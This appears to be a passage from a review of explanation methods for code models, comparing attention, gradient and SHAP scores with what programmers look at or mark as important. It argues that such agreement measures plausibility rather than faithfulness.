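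Gradients aren't necessarily more faithful than attention. In the deletion tests on English text in *ICE*, gradients did worse than random choices in 14 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 for attention. Most of these results were only slightly below 50%, so they may reflect noise. Even so, replacing attention with another method doesn't remove the need to test the scores.

### Comparisons with programmers

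Paltenghi and Pradel compared models with people instead. In *Thinking Like a Developer?*, they blurred the code of Java methods and recorded which tokens people uncovered while choosing a name for each method. They collected 1,508 of these records from 91 participants in 2021 and compared them with the attention of two networks that write method names. The networks' ordinary attention was mostly unrelated to what people looked at. Their *copy attention*, which picks words from the code to reuse in the name, matched people much better, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.47. This makes sense, since people choosing a name also look for words to use in it. Copy attention also directly affects which words the network outputs, which is a better reason to consider it faithful than its resemblance to people.

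The 2024 study *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* tracked programmers' eyes while they summarised code and compared their gaze with the focus of language models that write summaries, as measured by SHAP. It found no statistically significant relation between the two. The result is evidence about SHAP scores, not attention weights.

In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023), Kou, Chen and colleagues studied six models that write Python from an English description. Two programmers marked the important words in 1,138 descriptions, about 7 of 30 words on average. Kou and colleagues then scored the words by twelve methods, six based on attention, four on gradients and two on altering the input. They call all twelve scores "attention". The table shows, for three of the models, what share of the five highest-scored tokens the programmers had marked.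 Choosing tokens at random would give roughly 24%.

| Scores | CodeGen | CodeParrot | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 51.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% |
| SHAP | 33.0% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| Input × gradient, while writing | 46.0% | 57.9% | – |
| Attention, last layer, while reading | 33.8% | 60.1% | – |
| Attention, first layer, while reading | 9.8% | 33.8% | – |
| *Tasks the model solved* | *23.7%* | *3.6%* | *67%* |

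The first method replaces each word in turn with one predicted by BERT, has the model generate the program again, and measures how much the program changes. It matched the programmers most closely overall, and Kou and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods align best with people. But SHAP, also a perturbation method, matched them much less closely, and last-layer attention was the closest match for CodeParrot.

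The 9.8% for CodeGen's first layer is well below chance. These scores add up the attention each word receives, which favours early words in a model that processes text in one direction. Most of the descriptions come from the MBPP collection, whose tasks typically begin with "Write a function to", and programmers would rarely mark those words as important. The low figure therefore probably reflects this bias toward early words rather than anything unusual about which words CodeGen relies on.

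None of these three studies used a program classifier, and the people in Kou and colleagues' study marked English words instead of code. Itoh and colleagues did use code2vec, which chooses from a fixed list of names, but they studied only one programmer.

#### Why agreement with people measures plausibility

Comparing attention scores with programmers' judgements does not check what the model used, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it can measure only plausibility, or how convincing the scores are to people. If a classifier recognises bubble sorts by the name `swapped`, faithful scores should disagree with programmers who look at the statement that compares elements.

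In the results of Kou and colleagues, agreement was also a poor guide to a model's ability. CodeParrot had the closest match in the table but solved the fewest tasks of all six models. GPT-4 solved the most by far, yet it had the worst match under word replacement. A capable model may be able to recover the meaning of a description when one word changes, so that no single word has much effect.

The scores that people prefer may not be the ones that best match the words people mark as important. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students the ten tokens that each of three methods scored highest for CodeGen, and the students often favored SHAP. Yet SHAP agreed least with the words that the two programmers had marked. Its share of marked tokens was 32.9%, compared with 37.4% for attention and 41.0% for gradients. The students were judging the highlights alongside the code that the model had written,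 so they may have wanted something other than a list of the important words.

*ICE* measured the relation between faithfulness and plausibility on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For three language models, it checked whether explanations that better matched the words people had marked also beat random words more often in the deletion test. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for every model. Noise in the deletion test could hide a weak relation, but a strong one would probably have appeared.

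Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness doesn't show whether it reflects what the model computed. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants rated explanations from a method called FeatureSHAP for both faithfulness and usefulness, and the two ratings didn't differ significantly within any example. The participants couldn't observe the model's computation, so they could only judge whether the explanation agreed with their own reasoning.

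In an extreme case, after SHAP failed, Racharak and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why GraphCodeBERT had classified two programs as doing the same job. ChatGPT received the two programs, GraphCodeBERT's confidence and a few other examples, but had no access to GraphCodeBERT itself. Up to 98% of its explanations were correct. An expert programmer could probably do as well by reading the two programs, without learning anything about GraphCodeBERT.
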